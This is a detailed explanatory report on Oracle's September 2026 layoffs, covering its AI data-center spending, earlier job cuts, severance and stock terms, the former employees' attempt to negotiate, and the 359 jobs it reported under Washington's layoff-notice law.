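# Oracle's September 2026 layoffs, including 359 jobs in Washington state

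## Oracle's cloud business and its earlier job cuts

Oracle is an American company that sells software and computing power to businesses, governments and other organizations. On 14 September 2026 it began cutting jobs in the United States, India and other countries. It told the affected staff by early-morning email that this was their last day. Oracle reported 359 of the cuts to the state of Washington but gave no worldwide total. It had already cut jobs in August 2025, September 2025 and March 2026. Over the same period it spent heavily on data centers, where AI companies rent computing capacity.

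### What Oracle sells

Larry Ellison cofounded Oracle in 1977 and is still its executive chair and chief technology officer. The company became known for its database software, which organizations use to store and search their records. It has more than 400,000 customers, including Siemens and Britain's National Health Service, according to interactive investor's *Oracle spending plans make investors nervous*.

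Oracle also sells business applications for accounting, purchasing, personnel and sales. It markets one package, NetSuite, mainly to small and medium-sized organizations. A smaller hardware business sells servers and storage machines, and a services business provides consultants and technical help. Oracle Health, which makes software for hospitals and doctors, was formerly Cerner, a health records company based in Kansas City. Oracle bought Cerner in 2022 for $28.4 billion, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Oracle lays off staff at former Cerner campus*.

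Customers can license Oracle's programs and install them on their own machines, or subscribe and use them over the internet on computers that Oracle runs, known as the cloud. Oracle Cloud Infrastructure (OCI) is the part of the cloud business that rents out computing power. OCI customers pay for processing, storage and network connections, and can run their own software on them. Some rent graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips developers use to train and run AI models.

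Oracle had about 141,000 full-time employees on 31 May 2026, about 21,000 fewer than a year earlier, according to the annual report it files with the US securities regulator (*Form 10-K*, 2026). About 49,000 worked in the United States and 92,000 abroad. Research and development had 43,000 employees, services 34,000, cloud and software 26,000, sales and marketing 25,000, administration 11,000 and hardware 2,000. No union represents Oracle's US employees, but unions or workers' councils represent some staff in certain foreign subsidiaries.

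### From software licenses to AI data centers

A software license costs little to supply once the program exists, and customers usually pay again each year for support. To sell computing power, Oracle needs buildings, electricity and chips before it can bill anyone. *Oracle Is Squeezing Employees as AI Development Costs Mount* describes how Oracle stumbled in the move to the cloud and then recovered as a supplier to AI developers. Oracle's leadership reflected the change in September 2025, when Clay Magouyrk, until then the head of Oracle Cloud Infrastructure (OCI), became one of two chief executives.

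OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was the most important customer. Oracle had long been a small contender in the cloud market, and a $300 billion deal with OpenAI helped make it a major one, according to The Manila Times' *Oracle plans thousands of job cuts as data center costs rise* (2026). CRN's *Oracle Boosts Restructuring Budget To $2.1 Billion Amid AI Growth* (2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, AMD, TikTok and Elon Musk's xAI among OCI's other large customers.

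Oracle's fiscal year runs from June to May, and fiscal 2026 ended on 31 May 2026. Cloud infrastructure rose from about 13 percent of Oracle's revenue in fiscal 2024 to about 27 percent in fiscal 2026, calculated from the shares in the annual report.

Oracle has yet to earn most of the revenue from its AI contracts. Companies report contracted revenue that they have not yet earned as remaining performance obligations (RPO). Oracle (2026) reported RPO of $638 billion at the end of fiscal 2026, more than four times the figure a year earlier and more than nine times its revenue for the year. In August 2025, when RPO stood at $455 billion, Oracle (2025) expected to earn only about a tenth of it within twelve months and nearly a third after more than five years.

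Gerut (2026), in *Oracle is under pressure from more than $100 billion in debt*, reported that Oracle's operations brought in $20.8 billion in cash in fiscal 2025, while it spent $21.2 billion on capital expenditure, which covers long-lived assets such as data center equipment. Its free cash flow, the difference between the two, was slightly below zero. In fiscal 2026, free cash flow was minus $23.7 billion. Oracle made a profit in both years. A profitable company can run short of cash because accountants spread the cost of a server over the years of its use, while the cash leaves when the company pays the supplier.

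Oracle's management approved a restructuring plan, a program of job cuts and other exits, in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, between June and August 2025. The plan was expected to cost up to $1.6 billion, a ceiling Oracle later raised. Most of the early charges were for severance. Oracle wrote that it wanted to "further improve efficiencies in our operations" and mentioned its acquisitions as a cause. It did not mention AI in that passage. It told investors how the expected cost was divided among its lines of business, but not how many jobs it would cut.

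### August and September 2025

In the United States, the layoffs that followed are usually called a reduction in force, meaning that the employer permanently eliminates jobs. The term does not cover dismissals for misconduct or voluntary departures. Oracle had already cut several hundred people at Oracle Cloud Infrastructure (OCI) in November 2024 and thousands across the company in March 2025, according to Fierce Network's *Oracle cuts heads despite AI spending surge and big cloud wins*.

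The August 2025 layoffs began in Oracle's cloud unit, the fastest-growing part of the company. Workers there learned in the week of 13 August that their jobs were being cut. Bloomberg Law's *Oracle Cuts Cloud Division Jobs Amid Surge in AI Spending* (2025) cites two people familiar with the matter as saying that some of the cuts were related to performance and that the unit was still hiring. If they were right, Oracle was partly replacing some staff with others, and the number of people dismissed would overstate how much the unit shrank.

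The most reliable figures for the round come from WARN notices, which US law requires large employers to give workers and the state before a mass layoff. TechRadar's *Oracle cuts hundreds of jobs as AI push continues* reports 143 job cuts in Redwood City, California, and 161 in Seattle. The California cuts included more than 85 software developers and more than 40 directors, managers or vice presidents of software development, according to CRN's *Oracle Layoffs Hit Employees With OCI, Media Services, Sovereign Cloud*. Several of these employees wrote on LinkedIn that they had worked on OCI's media services or its "sovereign" cloud, which serves customers whose governments restrict where and how they may keep data. Their employment legally ended in mid-October, two months after the notices.

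There is less evidence about the cuts outside the United States. People Matters' *Oracle lays off 10% of India staff in cloud and AI restructuring* (2025) reported that Oracle cut a tenth of its workforce in India, mostly in OCI, and that the layoffs also affected Israel and Canada. Oracle did not confirm the figure and had not responded to Fierce Network by 14 August.

In September 2025 the cuts spread beyond the cloud unit to Oracle Health, systems architects and corporate staff. The trade publication DataCenter Dynamics counted more than 3,000 dismissals since August in the United States, India, the Philippines, Canada and parts of Europe, and Storyboard18's *Oracle cuts over 3,000 jobs globally in major restructuring drive* (2025) repeated the figure. Eurofound's *Oracle, Internal restructuring in World* (2025), an entry in a European Union agency's database of large layoffs, gives the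 same total and adds 404 planned cuts in Romania. The total is better read as a press estimate, although the entry attributes it to an Oracle announcement. The agency compiles its entries from the press as well as from company websites, and ITPro's *Oracle layoffs loom despite strong financial results* noted that same month that Oracle had yet to confirm the redundancies.

State notices again covered a few hundred of the jobs. Oracle listed 187 in Redwood City, 36 in Pleasanton and 31 in Santa Clara, all in California, and GeekWire found another 101 in Seattle. Outlook Business reported in *Oracle Lays Off 100 Staff in India amid AI-led Global Job Cuts* that about 100 people in India lost their jobs and that an Oracle spokesperson declined to comment.

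Kansas City had a longer history of cuts. Oracle's workforce in the area had already dropped to just over 6,000 by 2024, after the company bought Cerner. In September 2025, several long-serving employees received layoff notices, according to at least two people with knowledge of the matter cited by Pennic (2025) in *Oracle Confirms Layoffs in Kansas City*. The confirmation in the headline did not come from Oracle, which had not answered the local television station that broke the story.

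### The Bloomberg report and the round of 31 March 2026

On 5 March 2026, Bloomberg News reported that Oracle planned to cut thousands of jobs, perhaps within the month. Ford (2026), in *Oracle Plans Thousands of Job Cuts in Face of AI Cash Crunch*, wrote that the cuts would affect many divisions and that some would target roles Oracle expected to need less because of AI. Oracle also froze hiring in its cloud unit, which had still been recruiting the previous August. Oracle trims its staff regularly, but this round was to be broader than usual, according to Outlook Business' *Oracle Is Laying Off Thousands* (2026).

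Bloomberg reported two reasons for the job cuts. The first was a shortage of cash. Reuters' *Oracle plans thousands of job cuts as data center costs rise* (2026) repeats the phrase "cash crunch" and attributes it to the data center expansion. A company short of cash may cut jobs whose work still needs doing. The second reason was that Oracle expected AI tools to take over some of the work. Bloomberg's sources applied this reason only to some of the cuts, and they spoke before any of the dismissals had happened. They also warned that the plans could change, according to TechRepublic's *Oracle Reportedly Planning Thousands of Job Cuts Amid Massive AI Spending* (2026).

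Oracle emailed the layoff notices on Tuesday, 31 March. Staff in the United States, India, Canada, Mexico and other countries received them at about 6 a.m. local time, signed "Oracle Leadership", with no earlier word from their managers, according to The Next Web (2026). That day was their last at work, and Oracle cut off their system access at once. Fox Business' *Oracle laying off thousands of workers to cut costs amid AI push* reports, citing copies seen by Business Insider, that the email offered severance to those who signed their termination papers.

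heise online's *Oracle apparently starts layoff wave* (2026) lists cuts in Oracle Health, sales, the cloud unit, customer success (the staff who help clients use what they have bought) and NetSuite, based on LinkedIn posts by dismissed employees. The posts show where some of the cuts were made but give little indication of their relative size. Official notices listed 539 job cuts at the former Cerner headquarters in Kansas City, according to Pennic's *Oracle Lays Off 539 Kansas City Employees* (2026), and 491 in Washington state.

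Employees in India received the layoff emails on the morning of 1 April. Shinde (2026), in *What Oracle Layoffs Signal For Techies*, found estimates of the job cuts ranging from 2,500, according to company sources, to about 12,000 in other reports. An employee who kept their job told Shinde that an internal circular about streamlining said certain "legacy roles" would become redundant as Oracle moved from traditional business software to services for AI. By that account, Oracle was cutting the jobs because it was changing what it sold, not because AI tools were doing the employees' old tasks.

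Oracle did not publish a total for the job cuts. It declined to comment, according to Newser's *Oracle Has 'Difficult News' for Thousands of Employees* (2026), and *Oracle initiates job cuts amid increased AI spending* (Pattanaik, 2026) also had no statement from the company on their scale. Many articles used an estimate of up to 30,000 from the investment bank TD Cowen. CRN had cited that estimate in mid-March, more than two weeks before the first layoff email, so it cannot be a count of the people who received one.

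### The reports of August 2026

In August 2026 Business Insider reported that Oracle was preparing further cuts. It cited an internal document and people familiar with the plans, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle plans more layoffs*. Some teams would lose a double-digit percentage of their staff, and managers had been told to draw up lists of names. Oracle wanted to reduce its payroll before the second quarter of fiscal 2027 began on 1 September. By then it had recorded most of the charges budgeted for its restructuring plan, so it had limited room for another large round unless it raised the budget again or started a new plan.

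Oracle declined to comment on this report too, according to The Next Web's *Oracle plans fresh August layoffs as its AI spending spree bites*. The 14 September emails came two weeks after the date managers had reportedly been working toward.

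## How staff were told on 14 September, who was cut and what they were offered

### The email and the lost logins

Oracle emailed the US staff it was laying off at about 6 a.m. local time on Monday, 14 September. The email said that Oracle was eliminating their positions as part of a "broader organizational change" and that they would stop work the same day, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Oracle employees received 6 AM email*. *Oracle told staff on Monday that Monday was their last working day* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that most published accounts draw on Business Insider, which had a copy of the email and heard from three laid-off employees. The San Francisco Chronicle also reported that the notices arrived at around 6 a.m., and that some employees had lost access to company systems before then, according to The Pioneer's *Oracle begins a fresh round of layoffs in India* (2026).

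For those employees, the first sign of trouble was a failed login. Chowdhury (2026), in *‘We are grateful’*, writes that federated logins, which open many company programs with one account, stopped working for some staff, and that the messaging program Slack then disconnected. A senior principal software developer with 12 years at Oracle learned that he had lost his job when he could not log in to his work system, according to a LinkedIn post his wife wrote that day, which Chowdhury (2026) retold in *‘Unable to log in’*. The Jerusalem Post found similar stories on employee forums, including one from a person with more than 20 years at the company, but warned that these were workers' own accounts. These reports establish that Oracle cut off some people's access early, but not how many people were affected.

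Much the same had happened in March. NDTV's *Laid-Off Oracle Employees Tried To Negotiate Severance After Mass Job Cuts* reports that one employee told TechCrunch that the VPN, the secure connection to the company's network, showed that the user no longer existed. The employee then found that their Slack account was gone too, before the email arrived.

Oracle signed the September email "Oracle Leadership", as it had in March. It warned recipients that it would cut off their access to company computers, email, voicemail and files. It also asked for a personal email address where it could send the separation documents, according to an Indian Express report relayed by The Pioneer.

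Chowdhury prints a longer version of the email, in which Oracle promises to send the severance details and the termination date to the employee's Oracle address through DocuSign, an electronic signature service. Someone who could no longer open that mailbox would need the papers sent elsewhere, which would explain the request for a personal address.

The longer version closely matches the March email in IBTimes UK's *Oracle email laying off 30,000 employees*. It is more likely that Oracle reused the text than that Chowdhury reprinted the March email, because three phrases that other outlets quote from Business Insider's September copy ("careful consideration", "broader organizational change" and "today is your last working day") also appear in the March text. No second source confirms that the DocuSign sentence was in the September email.

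Oracle gave little explanation for the cuts beyond its "current business needs". In the published text, it did not mention AI, money or anyone's performance. It said it was eliminating the role but did not explain why it had chosen one role over another.

The last working day in the email is different from the separation date, when employment legally ends. Some of the exit terms run from the last working day and others from the separation date. For the jobs that Oracle reported to Washington state, the separation date was 13 November, two months after the email. Staff elsewhere may have had much less time. After the March round, a group of dismissed employees said that Oracle had given only nine days' notice to many people whom it treated as outside the notice law. The September reports do not give a separation date for employees outside that law.

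Oracle had told investors on 11 September to expect further restructuring, but it did not respond to questions about the layoffs from Business Insider or the Indian news site Moneycontrol. Throughout 14 September, people who had lost their jobs posted about it on LinkedIn, Reddit and Blind, an anonymous forum for employees.

### Who lost their jobs

Oracle published no list of the roles it had eliminated, so reporters relied on online posts. In *Oracle Cuts Jobs Across Engineering, Sales, Customer Success*, written for the trade publication CRN, Millward (2026) reviewed dozens of LinkedIn posts by people who identified themselves as former Oracle employees. They had worked in OCI, NetSuite, the former Cerner and other parts of the company. Their jobs included engineering, technical support, customer success and working with the outside firms that resell or install Oracle's products.

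The engineers' jobs varied. One had worked on software that connects restaurants' sales systems to delivery apps. Another had built data pipelines for Oracle Health to analyze the health of large populations. A third worked on the controls that determine which operators can access OCI's systems worldwide. Millward also found a site reliability engineer, whose job is to keep online services running, and a cloud security engineer who investigated threats and responded to incidents. One employee with an engineer's title worked in sales, preparing product demonstrations for potential customers.

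One of the support staff was a principal engineer with about 12 years at Oracle who handled difficult cases for business applications, including some for the US Department of Defense. The customer success staff included an executive with about 26 years at the company and a manager who had looked after large corporate customers for about six years.

Several people in the sample had been at Oracle for only about a year, and their jobs ranged from software engineer to senior director. Oracle did not limit the cuts to recent hires, its longest-serving staff or one level of seniority.

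The layoffs also reached staff working close to the AI build-out, the part of the business Oracle is spending most to expand. One program manager who lost their job worked on GPU availability in OCI's facilities, analyzing failures and pushing for repairs so that Oracle could meet the service levels it had promised.

Like the posts from March, these posts show where some of the cuts fell but not how large they were. People who want a new job quickly, or who work in fields where recruiters use LinkedIn, have more reason to post. Those who are embarrassed or negotiating with Oracle may stay silent. Twenty posts from NetSuite and ten from Oracle Health would therefore not show that NetSuite lost twice as many people, and a unit with no posts may still have lost staff. The posts also don't give each unit's headcount, so they can't show what share of its staff was cut. The job descriptions come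 from the employees themselves.

Kanchwala writes in *Oracle Has Begun Another Round Of Layoffs* that several teams reportedly lost a double-digit percentage of their staff. In August, Business Insider had reported a plan for cuts of that size, so the September figure may partly repeat the plan. Moneycontrol's sources said the losses in India fell most heavily on product engineering teams.

Oracle kept hiring for AI and data center roles while it made these cuts, according to Hale (2026), in *Oracle lays off undisclosed number of employees in restructuring*. As in August 2025, the company will therefore shrink by less than the number of people dismissed. It is unclear how many of them could move into the new jobs. A customer success manager shares few skills with a data center technician, but the program manager who worked on GPU repairs seems a plausible candidate.

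### Severance pay

Oracle offered its US employees severance of four weeks' base salary plus one week for every year of service. The Jerusalem Post and The Pioneer both report this formula, citing Business Insider. Taken literally, it gives an employee with 12 years of service 16 weeks' pay.

The correct figure for 12 complete years of service is probably 15 weeks. Free Press Journal's *Oracle Caps Severance At 26 Weeks As Layoffs Sweep India Operations* also takes the terms from Business Insider but gives them in more detail. In this version, the four weeks cover the first year of service and the extra weeks begin with the second, so an employee with 12 complete years gets four weeks plus 11. Oracle counts a final part-year of six months or more as a full year, so someone with 12 years and seven months would get 16 weeks.

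Early reports also differed over whether severance was capped. On 15 September Chowdhury wrote that the latest documents reportedly did not specify a maximum, although Oracle's standard policy set one of 26 weeks. On 21 September Free Press Journal reported that the 26-week cap applied to this round. The later report is more likely to be right because it is more detailed and matches the standard policy. An employee reaches the cap after 23 years.

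| Years of service | Weeks of base pay |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 8 |
| 12 | 15 |
| 20 | 23 |
| 23 or more | 26 |

The customer success executive with about 26 years at Oracle would get 29 weeks without the ceiling and 26 with it. Under the standard policy, Oracle counts service from the employee's most recent start date, so a person who left after ten years and came back two years ago would get severance based on only two years of service.

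Severance covers base salary only. For an employee who earns $156,000 a year, or $3,000 a week, 15 weeks come to $45,000 before tax. Oracle expects to make the payment about three weeks after the employee signs the severance agreement and returns company equipment. It may ask for part of the money back if it rehires the person within six months.

Some staff laid off in the March round may have received less than the formula implies. Oracle kept some of them on the payroll for the 60 days that follow a WARN notice. According to a former employee in a TechCrunch report cited by NDTV, Oracle counted that pay as part of the severance instead of adding it on top. On those terms, after the 60 days (about eight and a half weeks), an employee with 12 years' service would receive a little over six more weeks' pay, and one with five years would receive nothing more. It is unclear from reports on the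 September terms whether Oracle did the same again.

Other technology companies have offered more. Salesforce's standard plan starts at nine or 13 weeks, depending on the role, and adds three weeks per year of service up to a maximum of 30, according to Chowdhury. Meta offered 16 weeks plus two per year of service, according to CXM's *Oracle Rejects Laid-Off Workers’ Petition*. An employee with 12 years of service would get 30 weeks at Salesforce and 40 at Meta. Microsoft is harder to compare because the sources describe its packages differently. Chowdhury reports layoff packages of up to 39 weeks, while CXM reports eight to 39 weeks for a voluntary retirement program, and a company may well pay more for voluntary departures than for layoffs.

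Oracle was also preparing a voluntary separation offer, according to *Oracle expands voluntary separation program for eligible US workers* (Chowdhury, 2026). From 1 October, eligible US employees could leave with six weeks' severance. Those not meeting expectations could choose this instead of a performance improvement plan, a period of formal supervision that often ends in dismissal. The article links to a stock-news aggregator and cites no Oracle document, so the offer needs better confirmation. The layoff formula also gives six weeks' severance after three years, so longer-serving employees would get more from a layoff than from this offer, unless Oracle first dismissed them for poor performance.

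### Stock and bonuses

Many Oracle employees receive part of their pay in restricted stock units (RSUs), which are promises of company shares. If the employee still works at Oracle on a set future date, the shares vest, meaning they belong to the employee. Free Press Journal reports that Oracle cancels all unvested RSUs when it lays someone off. Shares that have already vested stay in the employee's brokerage account.

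Oracle also cancels unvested stock options, which give the holder the right to buy shares at a fixed price, as soon as employment ends. Departing staff usually have three months to use vested options, or one month if the options came from a company that Oracle acquired. They may have less time if the options were due to expire sooner.

Oracle cancels options when employment ends, so the separation date could be worth a lot of money. An employee in Washington state who stopped work on 14 September remained employed until 13 November. If Oracle applies the same rule to RSUs, that employee might still have received shares due to vest in October, while a colleague with a September separation date would have lost them. The published terms do not cover how Oracle handled awards due in that interval.

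Employees stop earning commissions on their last working day, but Oracle still pays any they have already earned. Their eligibility for the corporate bonus ends when their employment is terminated. Staff on sales or consulting bonus plans keep what they have earned under their existing agreements.

Oracle also has a plan that lets employees set aside part of their wages to buy company shares. Oracle normally refunds a departing employee's contributions for the current cycle, without interest, in the final paycheck. Employees who leave between 16 and 30 September, or between 16 and 31 March, get shares instead. Anyone whose employment ended on 14 September, the day of the email, missed the September window by two days.

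The March layoffs give some idea of how much employees can lose when their stock is cancelled. In a written survey of 272 laid-off Oracle employees, 27 percent said they had RSUs due to vest within 90 days, according to CXM. People who had lost stock had more reason to answer, so the share among all those dismissed may have been lower. A former software manager told TIME that he was four months from receiving about $1 million in stock, and that RSUs made up 70 percent of his pay. If the other 30 percent was all base salary, 15 weeks of severance would equal four and a half weeks of his total pay. A technical writer with three decades at Oracle lost $300,000 in stock, which she said the company had given her in place of bonuses.

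Employees and Oracle disagree about whether unvested stock has already been earned. In the *Letter from Current and Former Oracle Employees of Oracle*, an open letter after the March layoffs, a group of dismissed workers called it earned compensation. They said Oracle's leaders had told them to count it as part of their pay, in place of promotions and raises. Oracle grants the stock on the condition that the employee is still there on the vesting date. That condition is reasonable for someone who chooses to leave, but it is harder to defend as an incentive to stay when the company ends the job a few weeks before the date. Some employers let stock vest early or continue vesting for a few months, as Cloudflare did in its own layoffs. Oracle did not do so in March, and nothing in the September terms suggests that it has changed its policy.

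### Health cover, legal claims and visas

Most working-age Americans get health insurance through an employer, so losing a job can mean losing cover. A federal law, COBRA, lets many people stay on their former employer's plan for a limited time, but they usually have to pay the full cost. In March, Oracle offered one month of COBRA cover with its severance package, according to NDTV. The dismissed workers wrote that their regular insurance had stopped ten days after the layoff notice. CXM reports that Meta offered 18 months of COBRA cover and Cloudflare eight months of health insurance. No published document gives Oracle's health terms for September.

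Oracle's March offer also required employees to waive their right to sue the company in exchange for severance. The choice was hardest for people who thought Oracle had selected them illegally. The open letter said that the dismissed staff included pregnant employees, people with disabilities and people on medical leave, and it asked Oracle to review each case in which someone had been on protected leave or had recently returned from it.

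They also called the waiver too broad and doubted that courts in several states would enforce it. They cited *McLaren Macomb*, a 2023 decision by the National Labor Relations Board, which oversees US law on workers' right to organize. The case concerned clauses that stop former employees from discussing a severance agreement or criticizing the employer. It did not decide whether an employer may ask for a waiver of legal claims, so it gave the workers only limited help in challenging the waiver.

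In September, Oracle again made severance conditional on signing an agreement. The text of that agreement is not public, but it probably included a waiver of claims, since such waivers are standard and Oracle had used one six months earlier.

Employees on H-1B visas, which are temporary work visas for skilled foreigners, had a further problem because the visa depends on a sponsoring employer. When the job ends, the holder generally has up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change to another immigration status or leave the country, so a later separation date can give them more time to look for work. After the March layoffs, the workers asked Oracle to keep H-1B staff in active employment until at least 1 June, to support transfers of their pending visa petitions and to help with immigration matters.

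No published account covers what Oracle offered visa holders in September or how many it dismissed. The wife of the 12-year developer dedicated her post to people who work hard for their families "amid visa uncertainty", but did not mention her husband's visa status.

### The attempt to negotiate after March

The workers who wrote the open letter wanted to bargain with Oracle as a group. They asked for 16 weeks' severance plus two weeks for each year of service, the same formula as Meta's, with years before a break in employment included. They also asked Oracle to let stock vest if it was due within six months, and to pay for six months of health cover even for employees who didn't sign the severance agreement. Finally, they wanted at least six months of career counseling and immigration support, or $5,000 per person for retraining.

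Another dispute was over Oracle's classification of some of the employees as remote, which affected whether the notice law covered them. Several said they had not known about the classification, because they lived near an office and worked there part of the week. The letter asked Oracle to give these employees the full 60 days' notice pay, in addition to severance.

They asked Oracle to acknowledge the letter by 21 April and meet them by the end of that week, and were prepared to speak publicly if it refused. They said that lawyers at several national firms supported them and that two labor groups, What We Will and the Tech Workers Coalition, were coordinating the effort.

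The number of people who took part is uncertain. The organizers claimed more than 200 confirmed signers and conversations with over 600 people. According to NDTV, TechCrunch saw a letter from the group and reported that at least 90 people had signed a public petition. Both signer counts can be right, because the organizers let people join under their initials and kept their names from public view. By either count, the group was a small part of a layoff that ran into the thousands.

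The group's members also had little to bargain with. They had already stopped working, so they could not threaten to strike, and no union represented them. Each person could sign and collect the severance individually, and anyone who held out for better terms risked losing it. They could pressure Oracle mainly through bad publicity and possible lawsuits, and each waiver Oracle obtained could reduce the risk of lawsuits.

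Oracle declined to negotiate. One employee told TechCrunch that the company's offer was take-it-or-leave-it. Oracle would not comment to TechCrunch on the severance terms, the remote-work classifications or the failed talks. In September it offered its US staff the same severance formula and 26-week ceiling.

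## The 359 jobs in Washington state and the law that made them public

Oracle sent a WARN notice covering 359 employees, part of a larger round of layoffs, to Washington's Employment Security Department, the state agency that receives and publishes such notices. Reporters in Seattle had the number by 16 September 2026, two days after the layoff emails.

### What Oracle told the state

The 359 employees worked at two Seattle offices, the Russell Investments Center at 1301 Second Avenue and a building at 2025 Fifth Avenue, or remotely in Washington, according to KIRO 7's *Oracle laying off more than 350 employees in Seattle* (2026). The remote employees may live anywhere in the state, so the headline's "in Seattle" may not apply to all of them. *Oracle to lay off 359 Washington workers in November* (Wixey, 2026) also includes remote employees in the total.

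Oracle expected the cuts to be permanent and set the separation date at 13 November. Both offices would stay open. Oracle wrote that the layoffs did not result from relocating its operations or contracting out the employees' jobs, and that it did not expect them to lead to either. It could still hire people elsewhere for different jobs.

Oracle also stated that no bumping rights existed. Bumping lets a worker facing layoff take the job of a colleague with less seniority, who leaves instead. Such rights usually come from a union contract, as Nolo's *Washington Layoff Laws* explains, and no union represents Oracle's US staff.

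Oracle gave "a reduction in force and other terminations" as its reason for the layoffs, which describes the type of job loss but not the cause. It had used the same phrase when it reported 491 job cuts in Washington in March, according to RTÉ's *Oracle begins layoffs affecting thousands, CNBC reports* (2026).

"Other terminations" is also vague. State law does not count people fired for cause, so Oracle did not need to report them. Oracle may have meant individual dismissals that happened to fall in the same weeks. If so, slightly fewer than 359 people lost their jobs in the September round itself.

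### The "AI-driven" headline and the job titles

The Seattle technology site GeekWire attributed the layoffs to AI in its headline, *Oracle cuts 359 Washington jobs in latest AI-driven layoffs* (Schlosser, 2026). Oracle did not mention AI in its stated reason. That is weak evidence against the headline, because Washington requires employers to disclose whether they are relocating or contracting out the work, but not whether software has taken it over.

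"AI-driven" could mean that AI tools now do the employees' work, or that Oracle cut its payroll to help pay for AI data centers. The notice is consistent with either meaning. Oracle told investors in June that its use of AI had reduced its workforce, but it was describing the year ending in May 2026, before these cuts.

The cuts fell heavily on technical engineering and management roles, according to Schlosser. KIRO 7 names four job titles: software developer, software engineer, program manager and user experience design director, who oversees how a program looks and works for its users. Two of these are engineering jobs and at least one is a management job, which fits Schlosser's description. But KIRO 7 doesn't report how many people held each title, so the cuts may have been spread very unevenly among the four.

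Software developers held more than 230 of the 491 jobs in the March notice, or nearly half, according to Stiffler (2026) in *Oracle cuts 491 jobs in Washington state as it embraces AI-led engineering*.

Oracle had expanded in Seattle to draw on the region's engineers, as GeekWire noted in August 2025, so even an evenly spread cut would have fallen largely on technical staff. If a large majority of those laid off were engineers, that would not prove that Oracle singled them out. A fair test would compare the share of engineers among those laid off with the share among those who stayed.

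A full list of job titles can still show what kinds of jobs were cut, which the total alone does not. When Microsoft listed 277 Washington jobs in September 2026, software engineering was the largest single category, with 60. Another 77 jobs were in art, audio, and game design and production, according to Bishop (2026), in *Artists, game designers and producers hit hard as Microsoft cuts 277 jobs*.

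### The federal notice law and Washington's

The 359 jobs might never have become public without a state law little more than a year old. The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act covers employers with at least 100 employees and counts layoffs one site at a time. According to the Washington State Legislature's *Final Bill Report ESSB 5525* (2025), the federal act requires an employer to give 60 days' notice if it lays off 500 full-time employees at a site, or 50 if they make up at least a third of the staff there. A company with 3,000 people on one campus could lay off 499 of them and stay below both thresholds.

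Many states have added their own rules, known as mini-WARN laws. Washington's governor, Bob Ferguson, signed one on 13 May 2025 (Clark, Kaldor and colleagues, *Washington Enacts Mini-WARN Act Requiring Notice Before Certain Layoffs and Closures*, 2025). It took effect on 27 July that year and has no one-third test for mass layoffs (the law firm Seyfarth, *You’ve Been WARNed*, 2025).

The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Senate Bill 6106* (2026) amended the law in March 2026 and contains the current definitions. The law covers employers with at least 50 employees in the state. It defines a mass layoff as 50 or more employees losing their jobs within any 30-day period.

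| | Federal WARN Act | Washington law |
|---|---|---|
| Employers covered | 100 or more employees | 50 or more employees in the state |
| Mass layoff | 500 jobs at one site, or 50 if they are a third of its staff | 50 jobs within 30 days |
| Notice period | 60 days | 60 days |

Part-time staff do not count toward the Washington thresholds, but they are still entitled to notice. The law defines a part-time employee as anyone who averages fewer than 20 hours a week or has worked for the employer in fewer than six of the previous twelve months. A full-time engineer hired in June would not have counted toward the threshold of 50 in September, but Oracle would still have had to notify that engineer.

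Washington's law has no site test, which matters most to remote workers, whose right to notice was in dispute after the March layoffs. When workers are counted site by site, an employer can argue that someone who works from home doesn't belong to any large site. Washington's law defines an employee as a person employed anywhere in the state. Oracle included remote staff in both of its 2026 Washington notices.

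The state's own guidance is less clear. The Washington State Employment Security Department's *When Washington's version of the WARN Act applies* describes a mass layoff as 50 or more full-time workers "at a single site of employment". Another department page, *Washington state expands federal WARN Act requirements and penalties*, still gives an older test, the federal thresholds of 500 jobs or a third of the staff.

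The statute should take precedence over both pages. Legislators included a single-site condition in the definition of a business closing but not in the definition of a mass layoff, so the difference looks deliberate. The department also advises employers who are unsure to report the layoff, because there is no penalty for an unnecessary notice.

Federal law probably would not have required Oracle to give notice of the September cuts. The total was below 500, and Oracle had roughly 3,900 employees in the Seattle area in mid-2025, so 359 jobs were far less than a third of its local staff. The law would have required notice only if one of the offices was small and lost an unusually large share of its employees.

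The timing of Oracle's earlier notices in the state also suggests that the new law made these layoffs public. US WARN layoff notices' *Oracle America*, a compilation of official filings since 1988, contains no Washington notice from the company before 13 August 2025, 17 days after the law took effect. However, the compilation may have gaps, and Oracle may have cut fewer jobs in Seattle in earlier years.

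### What a notice contains and what happens without one

A layoff notice in Washington must give the address of the affected site, a company contact, the expected dates and the job titles. The employer must also state whether the cuts are permanent and whether they involve relocation or contracting out. Much of what Oracle wrote about its Seattle offices was therefore information that any such notice must include.

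The original 2025 law also required employers to give affected staff the names of the people they were laying off. The legislature dropped that requirement in March 2026, at the request of the Washington State Employment Security Department. Employers now send names and addresses only to the department and to any union, and the public cannot obtain them through a records request. The change took effect on 17 March, two weeks before Oracle reported its largest Washington layoff. Anyone can still download the notices from the department's *Worker adjustment and retraining notification (WARN) layoff and closure database*.

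An employer that gives no notice owes each affected employee back pay for every day of the violation, up to 60 days, at the employee's final or three-year average rate of pay, whichever is higher. It also owes the value of lost benefits, including medical bills that the lost insurance would have covered.

The state can add a civil penalty of up to $500 a day. According to Counsel Stack's *Washington Statutes § 49.45.050* (2026), an employer avoids the penalty by paying what it owes its staff. Under the department's guidance, the employer has three weeks from the layoff to pay.

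Back pay is a greater deterrent for a large company than the civil penalty, which would be at most $30,000 for 60 days. If each of the 359 employees earned $156,000 a year, a salary chosen only for illustration, 60 days' pay would total about $9.2 million.

Employees have three years to sue, and only a court can decide whether an employer broke the law. The department can investigate a complaint, but it expects to sue on workers' behalf only in rare cases where an employer repeatedly violates the law.

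### Sixty days between the last working day and the separation date

Oracle told its staff that 14 September was their last working day, but it set their separation date at 13 November, exactly 60 days after the emails. The 60-day notice rule governs when employment ends, so Oracle could take away logins and assignments at once as long as the staff remained its employees until 13 November.

Oracle left no spare days in the 60-day notice period, which begins only after the employer has served written notice on both the employees and the state. A separation on 13 November would have been a day too early if either notice had arrived on 15 September. KIRO 7 reported that Oracle had notified all the employees individually by then, and the state's database records when the department received its copy. In Oracle's three earlier large layoffs in Washington, the separation date came 61 or 62 days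 after the notice, according to the dates in US WARN layoff notices.

Oracle very probably paid its Washington staff for those 60 days, although nothing directly confirms this for the September round. If it had stopped their wages on 14 September, they could have argued that their employment had really ended that day, and Oracle would have risked owing them back pay and benefits for the same period. Oracle also kept some staff on the payroll for 60 days after the March layoffs.

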